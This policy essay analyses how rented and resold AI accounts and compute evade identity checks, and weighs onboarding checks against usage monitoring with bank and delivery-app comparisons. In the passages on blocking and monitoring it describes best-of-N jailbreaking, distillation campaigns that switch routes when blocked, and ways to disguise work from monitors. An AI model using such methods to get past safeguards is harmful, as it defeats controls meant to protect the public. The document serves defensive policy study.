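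An operator can also find some evidence of this without reading customers' files or code. It can usually see who pays, which network addresses administrators log in from, when machines are busy and how much data passes between them. If the same person manages all five accounts in the example, or one company pays all five bills, the operator has a reason to ask how the customers are related. Anthropic used similar evidence to link the distillation accounts.

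Training a large model can also leave a trace in network traffic. The chips usually have to exchange results throughout training, so if five customers were training one model together, large amounts of data would pass between their machines. The operator could measure that traffic even if encryption hid its contents. Independent businesses would seldom need to exchange so much data.

The traffic is much less useful as evidence when customers run a finished model. Each of the five could run its own copy and answer a different group of users, with little or no communication between the copies. A lack of traffic would therefore not show that the customers were independent, though heavy traffic would still be good evidence that they were working together. Training methods that require less communication would also make the traffic less useful.

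This technical evidence can show the operator which customers to question and give it grounds to doubt a reassuring answer, but none of it shows where a parent company has its headquarters. Five Norwegian firms working on a joint project could produce the same shared payments and heavy traffic as five nominees for a company in Shanghai. The operator still needs ownership records, contracts and plausible explanations.

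Compute providers can afford to ask such questions because the contracts are large. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, 160 H100s would cost about $2.8 million a year and 760 would cost about $13 million. That is enough to pay for someone to visit the customer, read its financial accounts and ask what it does. Providers also have far fewer customers of this size than a bank has account holders, so they can investigate more of them individually.

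Some data centre operators know less about their users than a cloud company does. Such an operator may supply only the building, electricity and cooling to a tenant that brings and manages its own chips. The operator can see how much electricity the tenant uses and who enters the building, but may know nothing about the people who log in remotely. The tenant is better placed to identify the final customer, but may not want to.

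### The government's case

The government presents the rule as closing a gap between buying chips and renting them. BIS (2026) says the rule will stop companies getting round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. It calls the control on remote access a "logical extension" because a licence was already needed to send advanced chips to companies from the restricted countries, wherever those companies operated.

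BIS is concerned that covered companies could use rented chips to train or run models that help with weapons development, cyber-espionage or disinformation. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, supported the rule. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he said it closed "dangerous export control loopholes" that China had used for years.

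A Chinese company can do the same calculations on a rented chip in Johor as on its own chip in Shanghai, but an operator can disconnect a rental customer. Egan and Heim saw this as the advantage of regulating access to compute. A government might therefore prefer supervised rental to refusal, especially if refused customers would turn to smuggled chips that nobody supervises. Case-by-case licensing leaves room for supervised rental, depending on how often BIS grants licences and on what conditions.

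The rule also leaves a gap inside the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres there and use them from abroad. Section 744.24 controls chips that someone exports or transfers abroad, and chips in a Virginia data centre might never leave the country. The 2024 proposal would have covered at least part of this gap by making American cloud providers identify their foreign customers, but it would not by itself have barred them.

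### Objections from industry

Morrison Foerster objects that the government makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were lawful. Operators that relied on the 2009 and 2014 advice could reasonably have believed the rentals were lawful. If officials now decide otherwise, a company that accurately identified its Chinese customer and kept good records may have supplied the evidence against itself. That would also give other operators a reason to learn less about their customers.

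How the government made the rule has also drawn criticism. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, and Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The rule took effect without the usual public comment period beforehand. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment, including on the threshold and how operators must add customers and sites together, but must comply in the meantime.

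Nanos and colleagues cite reports of immediate commercial effects. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries now covered by the licence requirement, and Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver servers they had already ordered. These delays can affect a Malaysian hospital with no Chinese customers or owners. But the delays probably result mainly from the licence requirement for the five countries, not from the test of who rents computing power.

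According to reports, data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had put loans for related projects on hold. If these reports are accurate, the rule was already discouraging open rental within weeks. Tenants that had given their real names would lose access first, because operators can act against them without uncovering a nominee.

In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, written a few days before BIS announced the rule, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) favour some limits on China's access to chips but warn that poorly designed ones would damage American interests. They expected Congress to move ahead with the Remote Access Security Act or something similar. The bill, which the House has passed, would let the government control remote access itself, whether or not any chips are exported or transferred.

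## Where the bank comparison holds and where it fails

The argument for monitoring rests on three premises: the onboarding check examines only the account holder, some holders will rent out their accounts, and the controller's conduct becomes visible only once the account is in use. The bank cases support all three for bank accounts, but the support is uneven for AI accounts. The onboarding check for AI accounts also examines only the account holder. Some people are willing to sell access, but how many is unknown. Some harmful conduct becomes visible too late for anyone to prevent the harm.

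### Who passes the check, and who sells

Identity checks miss the people who secretly control accounts. If anything, this is more true of AI companies than of banks, because OpenAI and Anthropic ask only some customers for documents, so most legitimate users go unchecked too.

There is less evidence about willing sellers. Taiwan's police count the people they warn for handing over bank accounts, but nobody has a comparable count for AI accounts. Qian's description of paid recruits suggests that some people will lend their identity, but doesn't show how many. There are no well-documented cases of nominees renting computing power.

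An AI account is also less risky to lend. Handing over a bank account can be a crime in South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore, whereas lending an AI account is mostly a breach of contract, and the usual penalty is losing the account. It can be illegal in some cases, such as when the holder pays with a stolen card or gives someone a model that export law bars them from using. Losing an AI account also does less harm, because a person banned by Anthropic can subscribe to a competitor the same day, while a person without a bank account may have trouble receiving wages. If demand for rented AI accounts grew, suppliers might find willing holders more easily than dealers in bank accounts do.

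People quickly replace blocked accounts in both markets. French criminals moved to other banks, and resellers of Claude can have a substitute running within hours. The NSA, CISA and FBI say the Chinese companies they accuse built systems that automatically switch to another route when an AI company blocks one.

Large amounts of computing power are harder to replace. A customer that loses 760 chips has to find another operator with that many to spare, sign a contract and move its data. Being cut off probably hurts such a customer far more than a ban hurts a reseller of Claude. But Heim and colleagues warn that a developer could divide its work among several compute providers, in which case losing one would only slow it down.

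### What banks, AI companies and compute providers can see

An AI company can often read what a customer wants, while a bank has to guess a payment's purpose. But reading requests is more useful for judging conduct than for noticing that an account has changed hands. A bank can check for a change of user by comparing payments with the holder's stated income. Many Claude users ask about cooking, tax and programming in the same week, so a new topic is weak evidence that a new person is typing. An AI company sometimes doesn't need to know who is typing, because it can refuse a harmful request whether or not it comes from the real holder.

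Even the full text of a request may be ambiguous. A request to find security flaws in a piece of software reads the same whether it comes from the company that owns the software or from someone planning to attack it. To tell them apart, the provider has to know who is asking, and a rented account is registered to someone else.

The bank comparison works fairly well for chat subscriptions, because the terms forbid sharing and a second user is a sign that something is wrong. It fails for developers' accounts, where thousands of users may be normal. Qian observes that a Chinese transfer station sounds functionally identical to OpenRouter, a legitimate service that gives developers access to many models. She describes different business arrangements, in which OpenRouter and similar services charge standard rates under agreements with the companies whose models they offer, while transfer stations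 exist to get round restrictions. An AI company looking only at traffic could easily confuse the two, so it needs to know which intermediaries it has approved and what they know about their own customers.

Compute providers usually cannot read their customers' code or data. According to Heim and colleagues, a customer can falsify much of its identifying information, such as its name, billing address and location, but can hardly falsify how many chips it rents or for how long, because the provider measures both for billing. Providers therefore have more reliable evidence of how much computing a customer does than of who the customer is.

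Software can also estimate what kind of work the chips are doing from measurements such as power use. In one set of experiments, it distinguished AI jobs of ten different designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues caution that researchers mostly ran the test jobs themselves, under more uniform conditions than in a commercial data centre. Even at that accuracy, a provider that classified 400 large jobs a year would get about 20 wrong, which may be too many if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Customers could also disguise their work, much as criminals split a large bank payment into smaller ones to stay below a reporting threshold, but the disguised work would probably run more slowly.

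### How much time there is to act

Banks in France and Britain recover only a minority of stolen money, but a late discovery can still help the person who lost it.

An AI company has no equivalent of a bank's recall request. The customer receives the answer within seconds or minutes and can copy it anywhere, so a ban prevents only further answers. A ban may still be valuable if it closes an account on the third day, when a criminal needs Claude's help for weeks to build and repair malicious software. It has no effect on a criminal who needed only a single explanation and already has it.

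Compute providers have the most time. Training a large model can take months, so a provider that discovers a nominee partway through can stop the work before it finishes. The customer may already have copied the partly trained model, but it would usually be worth much less than the finished one. The provider also has milder options than a ban. Heim and colleagues suggest limiting a suspicious customer's computing power during an investigation, and compare this to a bank flagging a transaction for review.

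### Large-scale copying and single dangerous requests

Distillation campaigns need many answers, which gives investigators a pattern to find. Suppose a monitoring system has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of flagging each request made for a harmful purpose. A campaign of 3 million requests would set off about 3,000 alerts, but someone who needed only five answers would escape notice 99.5% of the time.

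Now suppose the system improves enormously and flags half of all harmful requests. It would then have a 97% chance of flagging at least one of the person's five requests. But if staff don't look at the alerts until the next morning, the person will already have the answers, so a system with a high detection rate can still prevent almost none of this kind of misuse.

Anthropic's Clio system looks for patterns across many conversations. It once found a network of automated accounts writing search-engine spam because their requests had a similar structure. The divided projects that Qian warns about would be harder to spot, because requests for a weapons project need not be as repetitive as requests for spam.

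An AI company can respond to this problem by blocking a request before the user gets an answer. Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards that could block requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* relays Anthropic's statement that this happened in under 5% of sessions, and that testing had found no "universal jailbreak", a single method that defeats the safeguards generally. However, Amazon's researchers soon found a narrower method.

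Blocking depends on the request, so it works equally well whoever is using the account. But it treats a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner alike when they ask the same question. If blocking occurred in 5% of sessions, it would affect 500,000 of every 10 million, and most of those users would presumably be honest.

Blocking also has a weakness that monitoring can partly fix. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a request, hoping one gets through. If each variation had an independent 1% chance, 300 of them would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. A filter that discards each request after checking it cannot detect this pattern, but a provider that keeps records can link the attempts to one attacker and may be able to close the account after the twentieth.

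Whether the conclusion follows from the three premises therefore depends on the type of misuse. Monitoring deserves the extra weight against large-scale copying, because the controller has to keep using the accounts and the losses build up gradually. Against a dangerous request that takes a few messages, monitoring helps mainly when it catches failed attempts. If the first attempt succeeds, only a decision made before the model answered could have prevented the harm.

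### Reporting suspicions and sharing them

Banks have legal channels for sharing their suspicions. American banks must report suspicious activity to FinCEN, and federal law protects them from lawsuits over those reports. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act also protects banks that tell one another about suspected money laundering. French banks report to Tracfin and now contribute to a national file of suspect accounts.

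AI companies have a legal duty to report in at least one area. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the law requires OpenAI and other leading AI companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so OpenAI keeps flagged images for review even when a customer's contract otherwise rules out storage.

OpenAI has used its own threshold for reporting threats of violence to the police. In June 2025 its software flagged a ChatGPT account, and staff reviewed and banned it. They did not tell the police because they had not identified "credible and imminent planning". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that, according to Canadian police, the account's user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge the following February. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian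 government that the company had since made its criteria more flexible and that, under the new criteria, it would have referred the account to the police.

Banks generally have to report suspicious activity well before anyone can prove a crime, let alone an imminent one. If AI companies had a similar duty, they would report more cases to the police, but they would also hand over the private conversations of many people who were writing fiction or describing a bad day. Payment records can be revealing too, but they seldom contain someone's thoughts in their own words.

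Sharing information between AI companies raises a different legal problem, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes company lawyers as reluctant to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies. In late 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a particular plan, but the answer often takes months.

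OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do exchange some information to detect distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, later testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had "not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns. The Forum also doesn't include start-ups or SpaceXAI, so a controller whom OpenAI has banned could move to a company that doesn't receive the warning.

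The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has suggested that companies could exchange account details, network addresses, patterns of behaviour and "hashed prompts". A hash is a short code calculated from a text. If two companies have the same code, they have almost certainly received the same text, and they can find this out without showing each other what the customer wrote. Ordinary hashes match only identical texts, so they would be better for detecting campaigns that reuse a template than for detecting reworded requests.

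In July 2026, two senators and two representatives from both parties introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would protect companies from antitrust claims when they share information or help one another against six kinds of AI security risk, including distillation by Chinese companies and AI assistance with biological or cyber weapons. To be protected, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address those risks. The bill follows a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks, which Congress passed after companies still had doubts despite a reassuring statement from the antitrust agencies.

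The protection would give AI companies only part of what banks have. As Just Security describes it, the bill would make sharing safer but would not require anyone to report a suspicion. A network of rented accounts used for ordinary scams would probably fall outside the six risks. An antitrust exemption also doesn't settle what privacy law allows a company to disclose about its customers.

Antitrust law may not be the main obstacle to cooperation. Two people who developed an earlier version of the proposal and support the bill acknowledge in their Just Security essay that competition and personal rivalries may also discourage cooperation. When British financial firms removed money mules, they left most of them out of a database built to record them, so legal permission alone may not be enough.

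The politics have become harder because the same debate also covers a much bigger request. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported one attempt to legislate in September. A month later, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described AI companies' efforts to win a broad exemption that would let them slow down development together. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law could already accommodate such cooperation. Sharing a list of suspicious network addresses threatens competition far less than agreeing to delay products. But the July bill covers both information-sharing and coordinated delays, so opposition to the delays could hold up the information-sharing too.

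Another proposal would produce federal guidance on distillation attacks and bring the industry together on cyber defence (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

Heim and colleagues found that compute providers' privacy policies commonly allow them to exchange customer records with other companies to prevent fraud and reduce credit risk. These exchanges could help to expose five customers who share a stolen card, but they would be less useful against five nominee companies that pay their bills on time.

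### Contracts, technology and law that limit monitoring

An AI company can look for patterns only in records that it or its software can still access. Many businesses object to a supplier keeping such records because the businesses handle medical files, legal advice or trade secrets. Under a "zero data retention" contract, the AI company generally does not store the customer's requests or the model's answers after processing them.

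In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic concluded that such contracts left them too little to examine when misuse was spread over several requests. On 9 June, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' storage for its most capable models, and some customers in regulated industries then found those models difficult to use. Both companies have since offered arrangements in which software examines stored conversations that the customer controls. The table draws on OpenAI's guide to its data controls and its August announcement, and on Anthropic's retention policy and *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

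| Arrangement | Where conversations are stored | What the AI company's staff can see |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, by default | With OpenAI, usually for up to 30 days | Requests and answers in the abuse-monitoring logs |
| OpenAI zero data retention | Generally nowhere at OpenAI | Flagged images of suspected child abuse |
| The same, with Private Safety Processing | With the customer | The type and severity of an alert, and the same flagged images |
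| Anthropic's 30-day rule | With Anthropic or a cloud company | Flagged conversations, through a small group of approved reviewers |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | With the customer, if it chooses | No conversations, if the customer chooses fully automated review |

These arrangements are a sensible response to a stolen API key. If the software detects that someone is suddenly using a bank's key to write malicious code, the bank's security team can check which employee or program should have been using it. The team knows far more about the bank's staff than Anthropic does, and it has good reason to stop the thief.

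They work much less well when the customer is dishonest. Anthropic's new system sends its warnings to the customer, whose own staff investigate. If the customer were a nominee company, the warning would go to the people it was about. OpenAI also receives a brief signal that it can use to decide whether to act. Anthropic limits its arrangement to eligible organisations and developed the system with more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks. A sham company may find it hard to qualify, so the initial check on the customer matters more here than for an ordinary account.

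Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that filters still examine incoming requests from customers with zero data retention, and Anthropic keeps the filters' results even when it does not keep the text. Anthropic could therefore see that an account had set off the biology filter 40 times in a week, but without the conversations it would find it harder to tell a persistent attacker from a university laboratory.

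The 30-day limit also means that a controller who returns every six weeks never has two visits on record at once, unless Anthropic's software flags the first and keeps it longer. Longer storage would make such controllers easier to detect, but it would expose more confidential material to theft, court orders and misuse by employees.

Records may also be split between companies. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, when customers reach Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service or the version Google manages, the cloud company processes their data, and stored conversations stay in its systems. Someone who used both Bedrock and Anthropic's own API would leave part of the evidence with each company. A bank tracing stolen money can at least see the account number at the other end of the transfer.

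For compute providers, the main technical limit is confidential computing, in which the chips keep a customer's code and data in a protected area that even the data centre's operator cannot read. This protects honest customers from a prying or hacked provider, but it also makes inspection harder. Heim and colleagues hope it could also allow some inspection, because a customer might use it to prove a particular fact about its work, such as what data went into a model, without revealing anything else. This would require further development, and the proof would not show who had ordered the work.

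European privacy law also requires data processing to be proportionate. The General Data Protection Regulation accepts fraud prevention as a legitimate reason to process personal data, but a company may collect only what it needs and keep it only as long as necessary. Searching everyone's conversations for a handful of people who secretly control other people's accounts is harder to justify than examining accounts that already look suspicious. But patterns across accounts appear only when a company looks at many accounts, most of which belong to innocent people.

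### The best case for checking identity first

An identity check can make a ban apply to a person instead of an account. OpenAI has a system for recognising people who return after a ban, but the Tumbler Ridge user got past it and opened a second ChatGPT account. O'Leary writes that OpenAI discovered this account only after the perpetrator's name became public. She does not explain how the name led OpenAI to the account, and nothing suggests that the account was rented. If OpenAI had verified the names behind both accounts, it could have compared them months earlier. It is impossible to know whether that would have changed what happened afterwards.

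Someone in that position could still borrow a relative's account, but the relative would have to agree and might ask questions. This is a real obstacle for an isolated person but a much smaller one for a business that buys accounts from a dealer.

To recognise banned customers who return, a company has to keep some record of them, which conflicts with the promise to delete identity documents soon after a check. It could keep only a name and a coded version of the document number. This would catch someone who presented the same passport twice, but would probably miss someone with a common name who came back with a driving licence instead.

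Verified identities also give investigators a starting point. Heim and colleagues value compute providers' records partly because the records can link an incident to real people afterwards. This remains true to some extent when the account is rented, since a real holder, unlike an invented one, may remember who recruited her, how he paid her and which messaging service he used. This helps less if she lives in a country whose police have no interest in the case, or if she met the recruiter once and never learned his name.

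An identity check can also help with requests that a filter cannot classify as legitimate or harmful. If Anthropic knows that an account belongs to a vaccine laboratory, it can relax the filter for that laboratory and keep it strict for everyone else. It can then block fewer requests from honest researchers and more from unverified users. But the laboratory's account becomes more valuable to rent or steal than an ordinary one, so Anthropic needs to closely monitor the accounts that pass the check.

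The most familiar benefit of identity checks is that they make accounts scarcer and more expensive, but this affects some buyers much more than others. A distiller that needs 5,000 accounts pays any increase in price 5,000 times, so even a modest increase can hurt. Someone who wants one dangerous answer needs only one account, and even a price of $300 for a verified AI account would deter few people who were planning a serious attack. The checks therefore add the most expense for controllers who need many accounts, who are also the ones monitoring is most likely to detect.

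## Dividing effort between the first check and later monitoring

A reseller that goes through many accounts has to buy each one, and gets a certain amount of use from it before the AI company suspends it. Onboarding checks mainly raise the price of an account, while monitoring mainly reduces the use. An illustrative formula puts both on the same scale:

added cost per dollar of use = p / u

The need to obtain an account adds p/u to the cost of each dollar of use, where p is the price of obtaining a usable account, on top of whatever the AI company charges for the service, and u is the value, at official prices, of the use the account yields before suspension. An account that costs $30 and yields $600 of use adds 5 cents to each dollar of use. The added cost rises to 10 cents if a stricter check doubles the price to $60, or if better monitoring ends the account after $300 of use. Doing both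 raises it to 20 cents.

Neither measure is inherently better, so a company should improve whichever is cheaper to improve from where it starts. Suppose accounts cost 10 cents each because the only check is a text message to a phone. To add 5 cents to the cost of each dollar of use by monitoring alone, the company would have to suspend accounts after $2 of use, and it would probably suspend many honest customers by mistake. Adding a basic identity check would be easier. If accounts already cost $30 and last for months, faster suspension is likely to be the cheaper improvement.

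Chinese resellers typically charge about 14 cents for a dollar's worth of Claude, which gives a rough idea of how much added cost would hurt them. An extra 5 cents would take about a third of that revenue, and an extra 20 cents would leave the reseller with a loss unless it raised its prices or had other income.

The formula fails when one account is enough. Someone who needs $1 worth of answers pays the $30 once, whether the account would have lasted for $600 of use or $300. Doubling the account's price adds only $30 to the cost of their plan.

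The formula also treats the price as fixed. The first hundred people might lend their identities for $30 each, but a dealer who needs ten thousand may have to offer more, particularly if each person can verify only one account.

### Measured prices

The best price data cover a much weaker check than a passport and a selfie. Many websites text a code to a new user's phone, and vendors sell access to phone numbers that can receive these codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in the journal Science, introduced an index that tracks the daily price of this service for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives averages for the year to July 2025:

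| Country | Average price of one phone verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| Britain | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo-ID rules. This supports the idea that identity rules can make accounts more expensive, though the average prices do not separate the two causes. If an account yielded $600 of use, even the Japanese price would add less than 1 cent to each dollar of use.

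Advertised prices can also be misleading, so the p in the formula should be the price of an account that works. When the Cambridge team tried to verify American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large provider and more than 90% with another. If both charged the average American price and kept the money when an attempt failed, a working account would cost about $1.24 from the first and no more than 29 cents from the second.

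Demand also affects prices. In the month before national elections, the price of verifying a Telegram account rose by an average of 12%, and the price for WhatsApp rose by 15%. The researchers think people running influence campaigns were buying more accounts. If the price of Claude accounts rose after Anthropic tightened its checks, the cause might be the checks or demand for a popular new model. Comparing the change with account prices at a company that had not tightened its checks would help separate the two.

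There seems to be no comparable index for rented accounts or for accounts that have passed a document check. *Account Farmers and Sellers*, a survey of account-selling websites by the security company DomainTools, describes TikTok accounts advertised as having passed China's real-name registration. Another seller asked between £5 and €300 for Google advertising accounts. These are asking prices, and they do not show whether the accounts worked or whose names were on them. The $30 in the formula is similar to what dealers charged for Worldcoin eye scans, but nobody has measured the price of a verified AI account.

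### False alarms

The formula leaves out the harm that monitoring does to honest customers, which depends heavily on how rare bad accounts are. Suppose a company has 100,000 customers and 0.17% of their accounts are bad, the share of customers whom the French institutions cut off in 2023 on suspicion of receiving fraud proceeds. Its software catches 90% of bad accounts and wrongly flags 1% of good ones.

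| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 170 | 153 |
| Good | 99,830 | 998 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,151 |

Of the software's 1,151 alerts, 153 are correct, or about 13%. If the company automatically suspended every flagged account, it would suspend six or seven honest customers for each guilty one. For half the alerts to be correct without catching fewer bad accounts, the software could wrongly flag only about one in 650 honest customers.

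The same software's alerts are right much more often where bad accounts are common. If 5% of accounts were bad, about 83% of alerts would be right. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of AI accounts that are bad, and it may be well above 0.17%. An AI company can also apply its strictest software to a smaller group in which it expects a larger share of bad accounts, such as those that share a payment card with accounts it has already banned.

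Another remedy is to follow the alert with a second test. Suppose the company asks all 1,151 flagged customers to repeat an identity check, and 90% of the bad accounts and 1% of the good ones fail. It then suspends about 138 bad accounts and 10 good ones, so 93% of its suspensions are correct. But a willing holder of a rented account can often pass the second test, as she did the first. If only 30% of the bad accounts fail it, the company suspends 46 of them and leaves 124 of the original 170 running.

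Repeating the check only for flagged customers also takes up much less of customers' time. At five minutes per check, the 1,151 flagged customers would spend a total of 96 hours, compared with about 8,300 hours if all 100,000 customers repeated it.

These numbers are a reason not to close accounts automatically on one weak signal. Software can reasonably hold a request or lower a spending limit on its own, because the company can quickly reverse either step, as with the narrower holds that Thai banks adopted. A person should normally review the evidence before the company closes an account. Immediate suspension is easier to justify when the evidence is unusually strong or a few more hours of access could do serious harm.

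### Repeated face checks on British couriers

British food-delivery apps have a similar problem with rented accounts. Their riders are generally self-employed, and some have let people without the right to work in Britain use their accounts for a fee. The BBC's *Food delivery apps to tighten checks to stop illegal workers* cites a report in The Sun that holders charged as little as £40 a week for accounts on which riders could earn up to £1,000. Rent would then be 4% of earnings, but this compares the lowest rent with the highest earnings, so most riders who rented an account probably gave up a larger share.

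The American market looks similar. *Black-market groups on Facebook are reportedly selling Uber and DoorDash accounts* (Morris, 2025) describes an Uber Eats account for rent at $65. The Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group, found 80 Facebook groups for trading driver accounts, with up to 800,000 members. Many members may never have rented an account, so this figure does not measure how many accounts are rented.

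The apps have mainly responded by asking riders for selfies while they work and comparing these with the account holder's photo. Expectations were high at first. Around 2021, a rider quoted in The Grocer predicted "The end of renting accounts, finally." Uber had introduced such checks across Britain the year before.

People continued to rent accounts. The Conversation's *I'm always delivering food while hungry* describes how, in 2021 and 2022, researchers got to know seven undocumented migrants in one English city who delivered food on rented accounts. They also interviewed 25 documented account holders, three of whom rented theirs out. The sample is too small to show how common renting was, but the researchers had little trouble finding people who did it. One rider, Mario, constantly looked for new accounts in case his current ones stopped working. He seems to have treated suspension as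 a routine part of the job.

By June 2025, the apps had taken action on thousands of accounts, according to the Home Office's *Delivery firms to bolster rider security checks to stop illegal working*, but the government said abuse was continuing. Just Eat agreed to move from monthly to daily face checks, and Deliveroo and Uber Eats agreed to make theirs more frequent and more sophisticated.

Daily checks could make a large difference if the holder has sold the account and disappeared. Suppose a rider pays £40 in advance to use an account for a week, during which he would earn £1,000. If a check ends the account after one day, when he has earned about £143, he has paid 28 pence in rent for each pound earned instead of 4. But a holder who stays in touch and helps with the checks can keep the account running. She will probably want more money for this, so if the check doesn't reduce u, it raises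 p.

Published figures do not show which happened more often. The government and the apps have counted the accounts they removed, but they don't appear to have published an estimate of how many riders were renting accounts before and after the daily checks began. Uber's *Strengthening our processes to verify driver and courier identity in the US* (2025) describes selfie checks at unpredictable times and a plan to re-verify every active driver and courier in the country, but gives no results either.

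Face checks are also sometimes wrong. Some of Uber's British riders told The Grocer's reporters or other riders that the company had frozen their accounts because the software failed to match their photos. Biometric Update's *UK delivery apps increase face verification checks as widespread account sharing alleged* describes how a courier called Manjang lost his Uber Eats account after failed face checks and alleged racial bias. Uber said he had shared the account. Since either a software error or a shared account can cause a failed match, it is a reason to investigate.

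Since 1 October 2026, an app that lets riders send substitutes can face a penalty under British law of up to £60,000 for each substitute who has no right to work (Osborne Clarke, *Right-to-work reform extends liability along supply chains from 1 October*, 2026). It can avoid the penalty by showing that it had the required contracts, checks on substitutes and identity controls in place before the work began. Like a data centre operator under the American chip rule, an app therefore has a strong incentive to complete those steps, but less reason to look for renters who get past them.

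The government left the frequency of repeat checks flexible. The Home Office's draft *Employer’s guide to right to work checks* (2026) ties it to the kind of work and how likely someone else is to turn up in the worker's place. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, reports a recommendation to check at least once every 24 hours or every shift where the risk is higher. DLA Piper, another law firm, warns in *Draft right to work guidance clarifies the expanded regime* (2026) that the statutory code is stricter than the guide on this point. At the end of November, parcel companies were facing closer scrutiny of their Christmas staffing, according to Business Quarter's *Delivery firms face expanded employment compliance scrutiny* (2026). It is too early to know whether the law has reduced account renting.

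Face checks would help AI companies less than they help delivery apps. A courier meets customers, who can report a face that doesn't match the one in the app. Nobody sees the person typing to Claude. When a program uses an API key, there is no face to check, so a selfie from the account holder proves only that she is still reachable.

### Possible duties for AI companies

Several requirements in the British rules on work could be adapted for AI accounts. The likely effects below are mostly inferences from the experience of banks and delivery apps, because AI companies have published few results.

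**Low limits for new accounts** would reduce how much a buyer could use each one. If an account could use no more than $100 worth of tokens in its first month, and the company suspended it within that month, a buyer who paid $30 for the account would pay at least 30 cents extra for each dollar of use. The main drawback is that the limits would also restrict honest customers with large jobs, such as a start-up about to release an app. Dealers could also get around the limits by selling older accounts, much as Korean fraudsters moved to a kind of savings account that banks had not restricted. Even with a low limit, a user could still get a few dangerous answers.

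A company could soften the effect on honest customers by raising the limit after an identity check, so that only people who wanted heavy use would have to provide documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company framework, apparently Nvidia's, that lists identity checks for "users with high output needs" alongside caps on requests and time-based quotas. The evaluation gave the framework 0% for evidence that its containment measures would be sufficient, so the framework shows what a company might do but is weaker evidence that these measures work.

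*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a similar threshold for compute. Providers would record usage against verified identities and refuse unverified customers access above a set level. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) adds a check on whether a customer's declared use fits its official records. This would raise questions about a company that registered last month as a furniture importer and now wants 160 H100s. A nominee with a plausible software business might still pass, and the paper treats the check as one layer of enforcement, not the main defence against determined adversaries.

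**Re-verification after warning signs** would work best when the holder sold the account once and the buyer can no longer reach them. Uber asks for selfies more often when, for example, several devices use one account, and requires a new check when a customer reports that the wrong person turned up. An AI company might likewise re-verify the holder when an account that one person used in the evenings starts running all day from another country.

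Dealers could respond by paying holders to stay available. If a holder charged $5 for each of ten repeat checks, the cost of a $30 account would rise to $80. Over $600 of use, that would raise the added cost from 5 cents to about 13 cents per dollar, which would hurt a reseller but might not stop it.

Some honest customers will fail the identity check, lack the right documents or refuse to provide an image of their face. Morgan Lewis' *Expansion of UK Right to Work Rules, Part 3* (2026) explains that, under the draft British code, an employer that uses facial recognition must give workers a reasonable opportunity to prove their identity when the technology cannot confirm a match. An AI company could offer a video call, though it would have to pay for the staff.

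**A duty on resellers to know their users** would help most where resale is already open and approved. Deliveroo has a comparable rule for couriers. *Changes to how you work with substitutes* lets riders send a substitute, who must first register, upload documents and pass an identity check. Riders who skip this step lose their accounts. Deliveroo's Belgian page, *Selfie checks to keep your account secure*, requires account holders to keep passing identity checks themselves, to prove they still control the account.

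Registration does catch some people. NotLtd's *Deliveroo sacks over 100 riders in crackdown on illegal workers* quotes a letter to a parliamentary committee in which Deliveroo said it had removed 105 riders since April 2024 because their substitutes provided invalid documents. But a substitute who never registers gives Deliveroo no documents to check. Similarly, an unapproved reseller in Beijing would be unlikely to obey a rule requiring it to identify its customers.

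The duty could still make unapproved resellers easier to find. If Anthropic knew which accounts belonged to approved resellers, it could exclude them when it searched for traffic that looked like resale. More of the accounts its software flagged would then be unapproved resellers, and fewer would be false alarms. Resellers would not need to collect every customer's passport for this. Asking a homework app to identify ten thousand pupils would put children's data at risk for little benefit, but it would be more reasonable to identify customers who use thousands of dollars' worth of tokens a month. The British rules also require contracts that restrict further subcontracting and give a right to audit, which could help with chains of resellers.

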